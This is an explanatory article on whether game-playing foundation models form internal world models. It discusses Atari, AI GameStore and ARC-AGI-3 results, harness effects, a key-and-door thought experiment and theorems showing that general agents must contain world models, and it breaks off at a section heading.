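# Do foundation models that play games form internal world models?

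## What an internal world model is

An internal world model is a system's representation of its environment, which it uses to predict what its actions would do and to choose among them. The idea comes from psychology and has a long history in artificial intelligence. Whether foundation models form world models has become a pressing question because these large neural networks, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, now play video games, operate software and steer robots. *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing interest in whether such networks acquire structured representations of objects, goals and dynamics that support prediction and planning. Games are convenient for studying this question because they have exact rules, which a researcher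 can write down and change one at a time to see how play changes.

### Games, policies and two kinds of agent

The usual description of a game comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each moment the game is in some state *s*, which includes everything that matters for what happens next, such as where the player stands, where the enemies are, and whether the player holds a key. The agent picks an action *a*. A transition function, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), then gives the probability of each possible next state *s′*. In a game without chance, one next state has probability 1 and the rest have 0. The agent also receives a numerical reward at each step, and its task is to maximize the total reward over the whole game.

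The screen usually shows only part of the game's state. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, and a key in the player's pocket may not appear at all. An agent that sees only the screen has to combine what it sees now with what it saw before.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. It can be a lookup table, a neural network or a long search. Model-free agents either learn a policy directly or learn the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward that tends to follow it, and take the action with the highest value. Model-based agents learn the transition function, run candidate sequences of actions through it, and choose the sequence with the highest predicted total reward.

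Model-free agents can play well. With enough practice against a short-sighted opponent at noughts and crosses, a model-free learner will set traps several moves deep, although it has no model of the opponent and never searches ahead. Its foresight comes from the values it stored during practice. But it adapts slowly when the game changes, because those values are then out of date and it has to revisit the affected situations, often many times, to correct them. A model-based agent can correct its model once and plan afresh, but it needs more computation per move, and its plans are only as good as its model.

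### Three conditions

An agent has an internal world model, in the sense that matters here, if it meets three conditions:

- **Encoding.** Something inside the agent represents the current state of the environment.
- **Prediction.** From that representation the agent can derive how its possible actions would change the state.
- **Use.** Those predictions affect which action the agent takes.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) use much the same idea. They split world modelling into perception, which represents the current state, and prediction, which extrapolates from it, and they treat both as serving planning. Treating use as a separate condition is stricter, but it is justified because perception, prediction and use can each occur without the others.

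An agent could track the position of every enemy on the screen and respond to each arrangement with a learned reflex, without predicting what will happen next. A language model might correctly answer that lava kills the player, because its training text contained many sentences saying so, but fail to register that there is lava two squares to the left. An agent can also have good predictions available but use them poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines this last problem by studying when agents call on a simulator and how they interpret the futures it returns, and reports that current agents fail to use it effectively for foresight.

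The use condition should still be read broadly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, defines world models by function and allows several ways to connect prediction to action. A planner can compare predicted futures, a policy can train on imagined ones, or one network can produce predictions and actions together. The survey does not require a model to turn the predicted state back into a picture, so an agent that never draws the next frame may still predict everything about it that matters for play.

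### From small-scale models to neural networks

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) gave the idea its classic form. He proposed that an organism might carry in its head a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions", which it could use to try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. The process had three steps: translate outside events into symbols, derive further symbols from them, and translate the result back into events or expectations. By a model he meant a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the thing it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the way that tides do. Craik required the likeness to hold only in the aspects under consideration, so a model in his sense can be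 partial. A network can also meet the three conditions above only partially, for example by predicting walls well and enemies badly.

Craik's model already included the organism's own actions, but the psychologist Edward Tolman tied the idea more closely to choice. According to Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, he proposed in 1948 that goal-directed behaviour relies on an internal model of the environment, while other behaviour relies on the history of past actions and their results. This is nearly the same as the distinction between model-based and model-free agents.

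Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models* (1983) applied the idea to the study of reasoning. His paper *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010) argues that people reason by simulating possibilities rather than by applying formal rules of logic. Suppose someone is told that objects A, B and C stand in a row from left to right, with D in front of A and E in front of C. They can picture the layout and see that D is to the left of E, which the description didn't state. This works because the parts of the mental model stand in the same relations as the parts of the scene.

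The psychological theory is narrower than the later use of the term in AI and sometimes conflicts with it. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, argues that mental models are not physics simulations or networks of any depth, because neither can represent abstractions such as negation. AI researchers kept the idea of an inner simulation and mostly dropped the rest. Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture combined learning a model, planning with it and acting in a single loop.

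*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which made "world model" a common phrase in deep learning, built such an agent from separate parts. One network learned to compress each frame of a car-racing game into a code *z* of 32 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next code from the current code, the action and its own memory *h*. Both learned from 10,000 rounds of random driving, without access to the reward. A tiny controller with 867 parameters then learned to turn *z* and *h* into steering, acceleration and braking.

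When the controller received only *z*, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, with an average score of 632 over 100 tracks. Adding *h*, the predictive network's memory, raised the average to 906, above the 900 needed to solve the game. The agent reacted to this memory without simulating any futures. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a batter who swings before there is time to think. This looks like use in the broad sense, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction. Because *h* also summarises earlier frames, some of the gain may come from information about the past, such as the car's speed, that a single frame leaves out.

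Their other experiment shows that an agent can depend completely on a model that is wrong about the main danger in the game. They trained the controller to dodge fireballs in a scenario from the shooting game Doom, entirely inside the predictive network's imagined version of the game. When the predictions had little randomness, the controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the imagined game, where the monsters had stopped shooting, but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play at 210. More randomness made such errors harder to exploit, and the controller then survived 1,092 steps in the real game, where 750 count as success.

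### Video generators that go by the same name

Since then the phrase has spread to systems that are not agents. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) divides the literature into work on internal representations of the world and work on predicting its future, and places video generators such as OpenAI's Sora in the second group. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what the term means. It builds on a taxonomy by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who separates renderers, which produce images, from simulators, which carry a state forward in time, and planners, which choose actions. In this taxonomy, Sora is a renderer. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 also produces frames, but in response to a user's actions, so a person or program can move about in the world it generates. Dreamer, a descendant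 of the car-racing agent, learns compact dynamics and trains its policy on imagined sequences, combining a simulator with an agent that uses it.

Whether a world model counts as internal depends on where it is located and what relies on it. Genie 3 predicts the effects of actions that someone else chooses, so it resembles a replacement for the game more than a player. Realistic video is weak evidence even that a model predicts the effects of actions, because, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* points out, a future can look plausible whatever the action was. A video generator could still contain a state representation. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats such a generator as a world model joined to a renderer, but acknowledges that the internal state is implicit in practice, so researchers would have to find it.

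### The models that play

The same is true of the foundation models that play games, which come in three overlapping kinds. The first, a vision-language model (VLM), is a large pretrained network that takes images and text and produces text. To make one play, a researcher shows it some frames, asks for the next move and converts the answer into a key press. Unlike video generators, as Gao and colleagues put it, VLMs can reason in their internal representations and forecast in language, without having to produce the next state as an image.

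An action model is a VLM trained further to operate interfaces, games or robots. Some papers call it a large action model, or LAM. UI-TARS-7B-DPO, one of the action models that Oota and colleagues examine, started as the VLM Qwen2-VL and was then trained on about 50 billion tokens (word fragments and similar units) of interaction with software and games. Such training teaches a network which action to take, but not necessarily what that action does, so *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* classes the robot versions as primarily policies.

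A reasoning model, also called a large reasoning model (LRM), is a language model that has learned to write out a chain of thought before it answers. Its chain of thought may contain explicit predictions, such as "if I go right, the door will open". This makes prediction easier to observe, though the written prediction may not have determined the move.

Unlike the car-racing agent, none of these networks has a separate part labelled "transition function". If they have a world model, it is somewhere in their hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of activations that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input or output. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM, has 28 layers, and each hidden state consists of 3,584 numbers. Researchers can record these numbers while the model processes a game, then study what information they contain.

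### The key and the door

A small example shows why winning a game is weak evidence of an internal world model. The player (P) starts on the left of a grid. A wall (#) with one locked door (D) separates the player from a coin (C) and a gem (G), and the key (K) is directly above the player's starting position.

```
K . . # .
P . . D C
. . . # G
```

The player moves one square at a time. Walking onto the key picks it up, and a player who has the key can walk through the door. Moving into the wall, or into the door without the key, does nothing. The coin gives 1 point and ends the level, and the gem gives no points.

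One agent has memorised the sequence up, down, right, right, right, right and plays it without looking at the grid. The other has the rules above as a transition function and uses it to simulate all 4,096 possible sequences of six moves. Exactly three of them reach the coin, so it plays one of those. Both agents win every time, in the same number of moves. If the second agent picks the memorised sequence, recordings of the two games would be identical.

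If the door moves down to the bottom row and wall fills the old gap, the memoriser fetches the key, walks right and bumps into the wall until its list runs out. The simulator reads the new layout, searches again and finds an eight-move route: up, down, down, right four times, and up to the coin.

Next, the door is put back and the goal changes, so that the gem gives 1 point and ends the level while the coin gives nothing. The memoriser still walks to the coin and stops there, one square short of the gem. The simulator, once it has the new reward rule, adds one move down to reach the gem. It needs no practice because how the world works hasn't changed.

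Adams and Dickinson tried this kind of change on rats in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. When the lever came back, now without any pellets, those rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. In a later experiment, rats that had been rewarded for 500 presses instead of 100 kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness. Rats can therefore act from a model or from habit, and long practice favours habit. This may also apply to networks that have seen a game millions of times.

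In the final variant, the coin is the goal again, but touching the key kills the agent and ends the level at −1. The memoriser dies on its first move in every game. The simulator also dies the first time, unless someone has given it the new rule, because its model still contains the old one. After that, it can revise the rule and simulate the routes to the coin, which all pass through the key, so it stays away and scores 0. Neither agent wins, so a researcher who counted only wins would miss the difference between them.

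A model-free agent that learns values would fall somewhere between these two. After dying, it would lower the value of moving up from the start. But the key can also be reached from the square to its right. The simplest version of such an agent keeps a separate value for every square, so the first death wouldn't change the value of moving to the key from that side, and the agent would have to die that way as well to lower it.

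An agent could handle the moved door without simulating anything if it had a fixed habit of walking to whatever looks like a key, then to whatever looks like a door, then to the coin. Conversely, a simulator would fail the test despite having a model if its transition function specified that "the fourth square of the middle row opens" instead of "doors open". In real experiments, success after a change is therefore better evidence of a model than success before it, but how much better depends on which simpler policies would also have passed.

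Researchers also have sources of evidence other than play, and these are evidence about different conditions. They can ask a model what will happen next, or prove that any agent with certain abilities must have learned to predict. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact such as an object's position from the model's hidden states, or alter those states and see whether the model's moves change. They can also measure brain alignment, which is how well the hidden states predict fMRI scans of people playing the same game.

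| Evidence | Encoding | Prediction | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score in a familiar game | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Play after a change of layout, goal or rule | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, stronger if no fixed habit would pass |
| Theorems about capable agents | Indirect | Yes, where the assumptions hold | No |
| Questions about the next state | Indirect | Yes | No |
| Probes of hidden states | Yes | Only if they read out the effects of actions | No |
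| Altering hidden states during play | Yes | Only if the alteration targets a prediction | Yes, for whatever was altered |
| Brain alignment | Indirect | Indirect | No |

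## What game scores and transfer to new games show

Many claims that foundation models understand games rest on scores. Scores are easy to collect and to compare with those of people, random play and agents built for the same game. The benchmarks differ most in how much of each game is new to the model.

### Familiar games

*Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, had four VLMs play seven Atari games, including Space Invaders, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. At each step a model received the current frame, the two previous frames with its replies to them, and a list of the available actions. It answered with a short justification and an action. Each model played four rounds of 1,000 steps per game. The researchers gave the models no practice, but the models had almost certainly read about these games, whose rules, levels and graphics were decades old.

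OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, averaging 23.2% of the human score, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst, averaging 8.5%. Waytowich and colleagues concluded that such models could not yet control a game without further training. They also argued that because the models outperformed random play, their decisions "reflect a basic comprehension of the game mechanics".

The figures support this only in part. All four models did worse than random play at Pong, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than random play in five of the seven games. Percentages of the human score also make weak players look better than they are, because random play earns points too. In the six games other than Pong, random play averaged about 10% of the human score and GPT-4o about 25%. But a player needs little foresight to beat random play. In Space Invaders, where GPT-4o came closest to the human score, a player could probably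 do it by firing constantly and reflexively moving out from under anything that falls.

### Unfamiliar games

A harder test uses games the player has not seen before. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started from popular titles in Apple's App Store and on the games shop Steam. They had a language model write a simplified version of each and fix the faults they found while playing, until they had 100 working games. They then gave 106 people and seven VLMs two minutes per game. Each person played ten games. The models were too slow to play live, so the software paused the game every second and requested the key presses for the next second. It also gave the models a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes.

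The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score. The models scored below 1% of the human median in 30–40% of the games, and between 10% and 30% in most of the others. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which falls sharply with each near-zero score. For example, a model that scored 1% in 35 of 100 games and 25% in the other 65 would average about 8%.

Three annotators also rated how much each game required each of seven abilities, including learning a world model. The models did worst in games that relied heavily on memory, planning and world-model learning, and Ying and colleagues concluded that models struggle when a game's rules and mechanics are unclear. But the ratings describe the games, not what happens inside the models. A game with hidden rules may also require memory and planning, and scores fell as games required more abilities, so we can't tell from these results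 which ability failed.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark whose games are less familiar to the player. Its 135 hand-made games are each played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, and gets no explanation of what the actions do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and any close resemblance to existing video games. Each game is therefore entirely new to the player at the first level, and later levels combine its mechanics in ways the player has not yet seen.

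Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this criterion and does not mean that any one person solved them all.

The score measures how few actions an agent needs. If a typical successful human takes *h* actions to finish a level and the agent takes *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with limited extra credit for beating the human figure. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The software ends the attempt at about five times the human figure. Later levels weigh more than early ones. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

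At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. An agent that matched human efficiency on the first level of every game and then got stuck would have scored almost 7%, so the models had made very little progress in the games. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results*, the Foundation's public table, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month. By November it listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

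Many smaller models still score near the bottom. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on the games in November, although it had solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in the older ARC-AGI-2, where the player infers a rule from finished examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved about as many of those puzzles (83.9%) but scored 72.44% on the games. The comparison is loose because the software around the two models may have differed, but it suggests that inferring a rule from examples someone else chose is a different skill from finding the rule through one's own actions.

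### Points that don't require a better model

The simplest way to score without a world model is to memorise a solution. Like the memorising agent in the key-and-door grid, a program released by the Foundation repeats stored solutions, and it gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human play. Because public games can be solved this way, the Foundation keeps results on them off its official leaderboard and tests models on private games.

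Training data can also help less directly. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the puzzles' standard colour codes, but the prompt didn't include them or name the benchmark. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. It also described how a developer could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train a model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. With enough practice puzzles, few test puzzles would differ much from something the model had already solved. Keeping a benchmark's games private prevents direct copying, but a developer could still train a model on similar games.

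A player can also win a level with the wrong theory of the game, so a good score on that level doesn't show that it understood the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored below 1%. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the next one depended on the real mechanic, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and Opus never recovered.

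Search can also substitute for a world model. Before the launch, the Foundation ran a competition on early versions of the games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried those, but it didn't predict what the change would be. The runner-up kept a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them. This map is a kind of transition function, but it covers only screens the agent has already visited. According to the Foundation, both agents explored as many actions as they could to try to find a winning combination.

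The competition rules allowed extensive blind search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game allowed up to 96,000 steps, and that action counts only broke ties between agents that had completed the same number of levels. Even so, StochasticGoose won with just 12.58%. Under the present scoring, which cuts off an agent at five times the human median, such search scores almost nothing.

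### Memory and tools outside the network

The largest effects on scores have come from the harness, the software that passes frames to the model and its actions back to the game. A language model's weights do not change while it plays, so the harness has to include any information about earlier moves in each request. An ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, so a full record of the game soon becomes too long to send. If the model infers on move 10 that a certain button rotates a bar, and the harness drops this conclusion, the model has to infer it again on move 11.

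ARC Prize now tests models with two kinds of harness. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same comparison for newer models.

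| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best score Faisal reports on the standard harness is 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Each row of the table compares scores from the same network, so what the network learned in training can't explain the gap between them.

Results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest the same thing. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. On the standard harness, the model may have used much of its extra reasoning to work out again conclusions that the adapter would have kept.

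This memory is fair to allow, since people playing the same games also remember what they tried a minute ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on retained reasoning and compression for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that are open to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

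A harness made for the benchmark can give a model much more than memory. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search its own history. In a variant of one game, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game Opus scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen games.

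Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the increase.

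With Schema, the system as a whole clearly has a world model, because it includes a readable program that represents the state, predicts the effects of actions and guides the choice of moves. The network worked out the rules, which is the hard part. But the harness supplied the plan to build a model and search through it, so the score does not show that the network would do this unprompted, or that its hidden states contain anything resembling the program.

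### Low scores that hide a good model

A player may know the rules and still lose, sometimes because it perceives the game poorly. Even an agent with a perfect transition function will plan badly if it starts with the objects in the wrong positions. Waytowich and colleagues also questioned their models about single screenshots, and the models were much better at naming the objects than at placing them relative to each other.

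The Foundation argues that perception is not the obstacle in ARC-AGI-3, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in the Duke test with frames in the same format. This is convincing for that game, but it doesn't explain why Opus stayed at zero in the other one.

Game speed can also affect scores. In the Atari tests, each choice covered eight frames, which made it hard to control the bat precisely in Pong. Waytowich and colleagues suggest that Pong's demands for speed and accuracy explain the poor scores there. Ying and colleagues checked whether slow reactions explained their own results, and found that models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, where timing hardly matters, as they did overall. Reaction time is therefore probably not the main explanation, at least for those models.

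The harder cases are those in which a model identifies relevant information but does not use it. In one of the replays that ARC Prize analysed, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target picture. ARC Prize classes this as a failure to turn a local observation into a world model. It may equally have been a planning failure, since Opus had identified what both actions did but had not found a sequence that reached the goal.

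GPT-5.5 had a related problem in a game with mirrored movement. It named the mirror effect but kept returning to theories borrowed from Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in other games. Reasoning models that had won a level often repeated the winning moves exactly, even after describing a shorter route.

Efficiency scoring can also penalize exploration. An agent that spends its early moves testing every object may end up with a better model of the game than one that rushes to the exit, but it uses more actions. If it takes three times as many actions as the human baseline, it scores 11% for the level.

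Success in a game is more informative than failure. To do well on ARC-AGI-3, a player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan a route to it. A high score is evidence that the system did all four, while a low score could come from failing at any one of them.

### The best case for behaviour

GPT-6 Astra's result is about as strong as evidence from play alone can get. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% on private games without being told the rules. According to ARC Prize, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

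That rules out several simpler explanations. A memorised walkthrough is unlikely, because these games were private and had little in common with the public ones. Luck is also very unlikely, because the Foundation required that a million random steps fail to beat any level after the first. The action limit rules out the long searches that won the early competition. A fixed reflex from one game would not work across dozens of games with different mechanics, and a wrong theory that happens to work on one level, like Opus's belief about teleporting, would usually fail when a later level relied on the real rule.

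ARC Prize credits Astra's success to "compact symbolic world models" that it built during play. In its notes, Astra wrote the game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces notes that record the current level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, accepts that Astra creates and manipulates such world models, but he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

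A very broad policy could still explain Astra's results. Astra may have practised on so many puzzle games, including ones resembling these, that it can recognise the kind of mechanic after a few moves and apply a routine that works for it. The designers tried to limit this by treating two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. But all the games draw on the same basic ideas, such as objects, collisions, symmetry and gravity, and a large enough stock of routines might cover most combinations. The rules Astra wrote are evidence against this explanation, since a player relying on routines would have little use for them, but they don't refute it, because what a model writes may not determine its moves.

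Another possibility is that the world model exists mostly in the notes. A system that writes down the rules and the current state, reads them back and reasons from them to choose a move can meet all three conditions for having a world model. Its hidden states would then need to contain only enough to read the notes and take the next reasoning step. Researchers looking for the model inside the network could therefore miss most of what made the play successful if they record hidden states on a single frame, without the notes.

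ARC-AGI-3 also tests only one kind of prediction, because nothing in its games changes until the player acts. Many Atari-style games require an agent to anticipate where a moving enemy will be in half a second, but an agent can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without this ability.

GPT-6 Astra's score is also no evidence that other networks have a model of the games they are shown. Oota and colleagues compared brain activity with networks of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small enough for researchers to run themselves and record layer by layer. Many smaller systems scored low on ARC-AGI-3, which is a reason not to assume that the networks in this study have such a model.

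## When competent behaviour implies a world model

A player that can reach any goal set in a game is harder to explain without a world model than one that wins a single game, which it may have memorised. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show a limit to this in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, a researcher can work out the environment's transition function from its choices alone.

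### The theorem

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must see the full state and be able to reach any state from any other, so a game in which the player can die qualifies only if it restarts after a death.

The agent receives a goal along with the state. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot reliably picks the more promising option, its choice carries information about how likely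 each one is to work.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 40% of the time where the best agent would succeed 50% of the time. The theorem states that the policy of such an agent, if it always makes the same choice in the same situation, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

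|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

for any *n* above 1. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, an estimate of its probability derived from even a perfect agent with goals of depth 201 is guaranteed to be accurate only to within about one percentage point, as large as the probability itself. Agents with limited foresight can therefore be ignorant of unlikely transitions.

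### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose a game has a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.25. A researcher who doesn't know this number gives the agent a choice of two goals:

- press left first, then push the door ten times in all, with the door opening at most *k* times;
- press right first, then push the door ten times in all, with the door opening more than *k* times.

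The door closes between pushes, and the agent returns to it. The agent's first key press, made before it pushes the door, shows which goal it has chosen.

The researcher repeats the offer with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At *k* = 1 the best possible chance of success is 24% for the first goal and 76% for the second, so a perfect agent presses right. At *k* = 2 the chances are 53% and 47%, so it presses left. The switch at 2 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.2.

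An agent with δ = 0.9 might switch at any *k* from 1 to 4, which gives an estimate between 0.1 and 0.4. But it can't press left at *k* = 0, because the chance that the door never opens is 6%, less than a tenth of the 94% chance that it opens at least once.

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the first key press is one subgoal and each push adds two, one for the push and one for its outcome. The theorem gives the following bound for this door.

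| Pushes | Depth *n* | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.433 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.043 |

These are worst cases, and the perfect agent's actual error with ten pushes was only 0.05. The table also shows that more pushes can make up for unreliability. An agent with a tenth of the best success rate needs ten times as many pushes as a perfect agent for the same guarantee.

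When a transition is certain or impossible, the bound is zero. If the researcher knows that a game involves no chance, a single trial is enough to establish each rule. In the key-and-door grid, the researcher could ask the agent either to press up first and later get through the locked door without the key, or to press right first and later walk into the door without the key and stay put. A competent agent presses right, while the memorising agent presses up whatever the goal, because its list begins with up.

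To recover the whole transition function, the researcher repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. A game with 1,000 states and five actions has five million such combinations. The agent has to be competent at the goals relevant to each combination, but not at every possible goal.

### One-step goals and good regulators

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it only has to reach goals at the very next step. Suppose the goal is to be through the door after one move, and the agent chooses action A over action B. This shows that A is at least as likely to work as B, but the chances could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 98%. Their proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

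This result applies to agents with one-step goals, which are different from agents that choose one move at a time. A VLM that returns a single key press per frame may still be pursuing a distant goal. An agent with only one-step goals could also have a world model, since the result shows only that it doesn't need one.

In a well-known predecessor to this theorem, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A thermostat, for instance, would have to mirror the temperature changes it corrects.

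According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby then counted this set of responses as the model. But the responses could all be the same, so a heater that always runs at the same power could count as having a model. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, who called the claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure. A constant response would fail the sticking-door test, because the agent must change its first move as *k* rises.

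### How game benchmarks fall short of the conditions

Most benchmarks set one goal per game or level, and the best policy for one goal reveals little about the rest of the game. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, for an observer who initially knows nothing, an optimal policy for one reward carries exactly *N* log *M* bits of information about an environment with *N* states and *M* actions. With 100 states and five actions, this is about 232 bits. The full rules of a game that size could take about 3,322 bits even without chance, because each of the 500 state-action pairs might lead to any of the 100 states.

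GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because Astra reached only a few goals in each of many games and the theorem requires competence at many goals in a single game.

The procedure also requires the researcher to know what the agent is trying to do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal. For example, a player that avoids a coin may believe that coins are deadly, or may simply not want one. Players in ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the goal, so a researcher can't assume they are pursuing the right one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history and aren't told which task they are in. It concludes that any information about the world must then be in their memory. For a language model, this memory could include its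 written notes.

#### Partial observation

Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it can't see, such as those missing from a game's screen. Several researchers have since studied this.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random. For these agents δ must be below 1/2, because an agent could keep its failure rate at or below 1/2 by tossing a coin between the two options, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

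The extension is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After the first key press, it can succeed by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. The result also does not hold in general if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

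*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an argument that applies more naturally to games. Suppose the screen doesn't show whether the player holds the key to a door. Two histories can then end on the same frame, one with the key and one without. If the agent has to bet on whether it can walk through the door, the right bet depends on which history occurred. An agent whose memory is the same after both must sometimes bet wrongly. Nayebi proves that an agent can keep its average failure rate on such bets low only if its memory distinguishes between histories that warrant different confident predictions. This result is about the agent's internal state, but it doesn't specify what form the memory takes, and it covers only the distinctions that the bets test.

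Another useful feature of games is that they restart. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav use restarts to put an agent through the same history repeatedly. They show that an agent must implicitly encode a model of how its observations change if it is optimal on a rich enough class of goals. However, assuming that an agent is optimal is much stronger than assuming that it is good.

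#### Average scores

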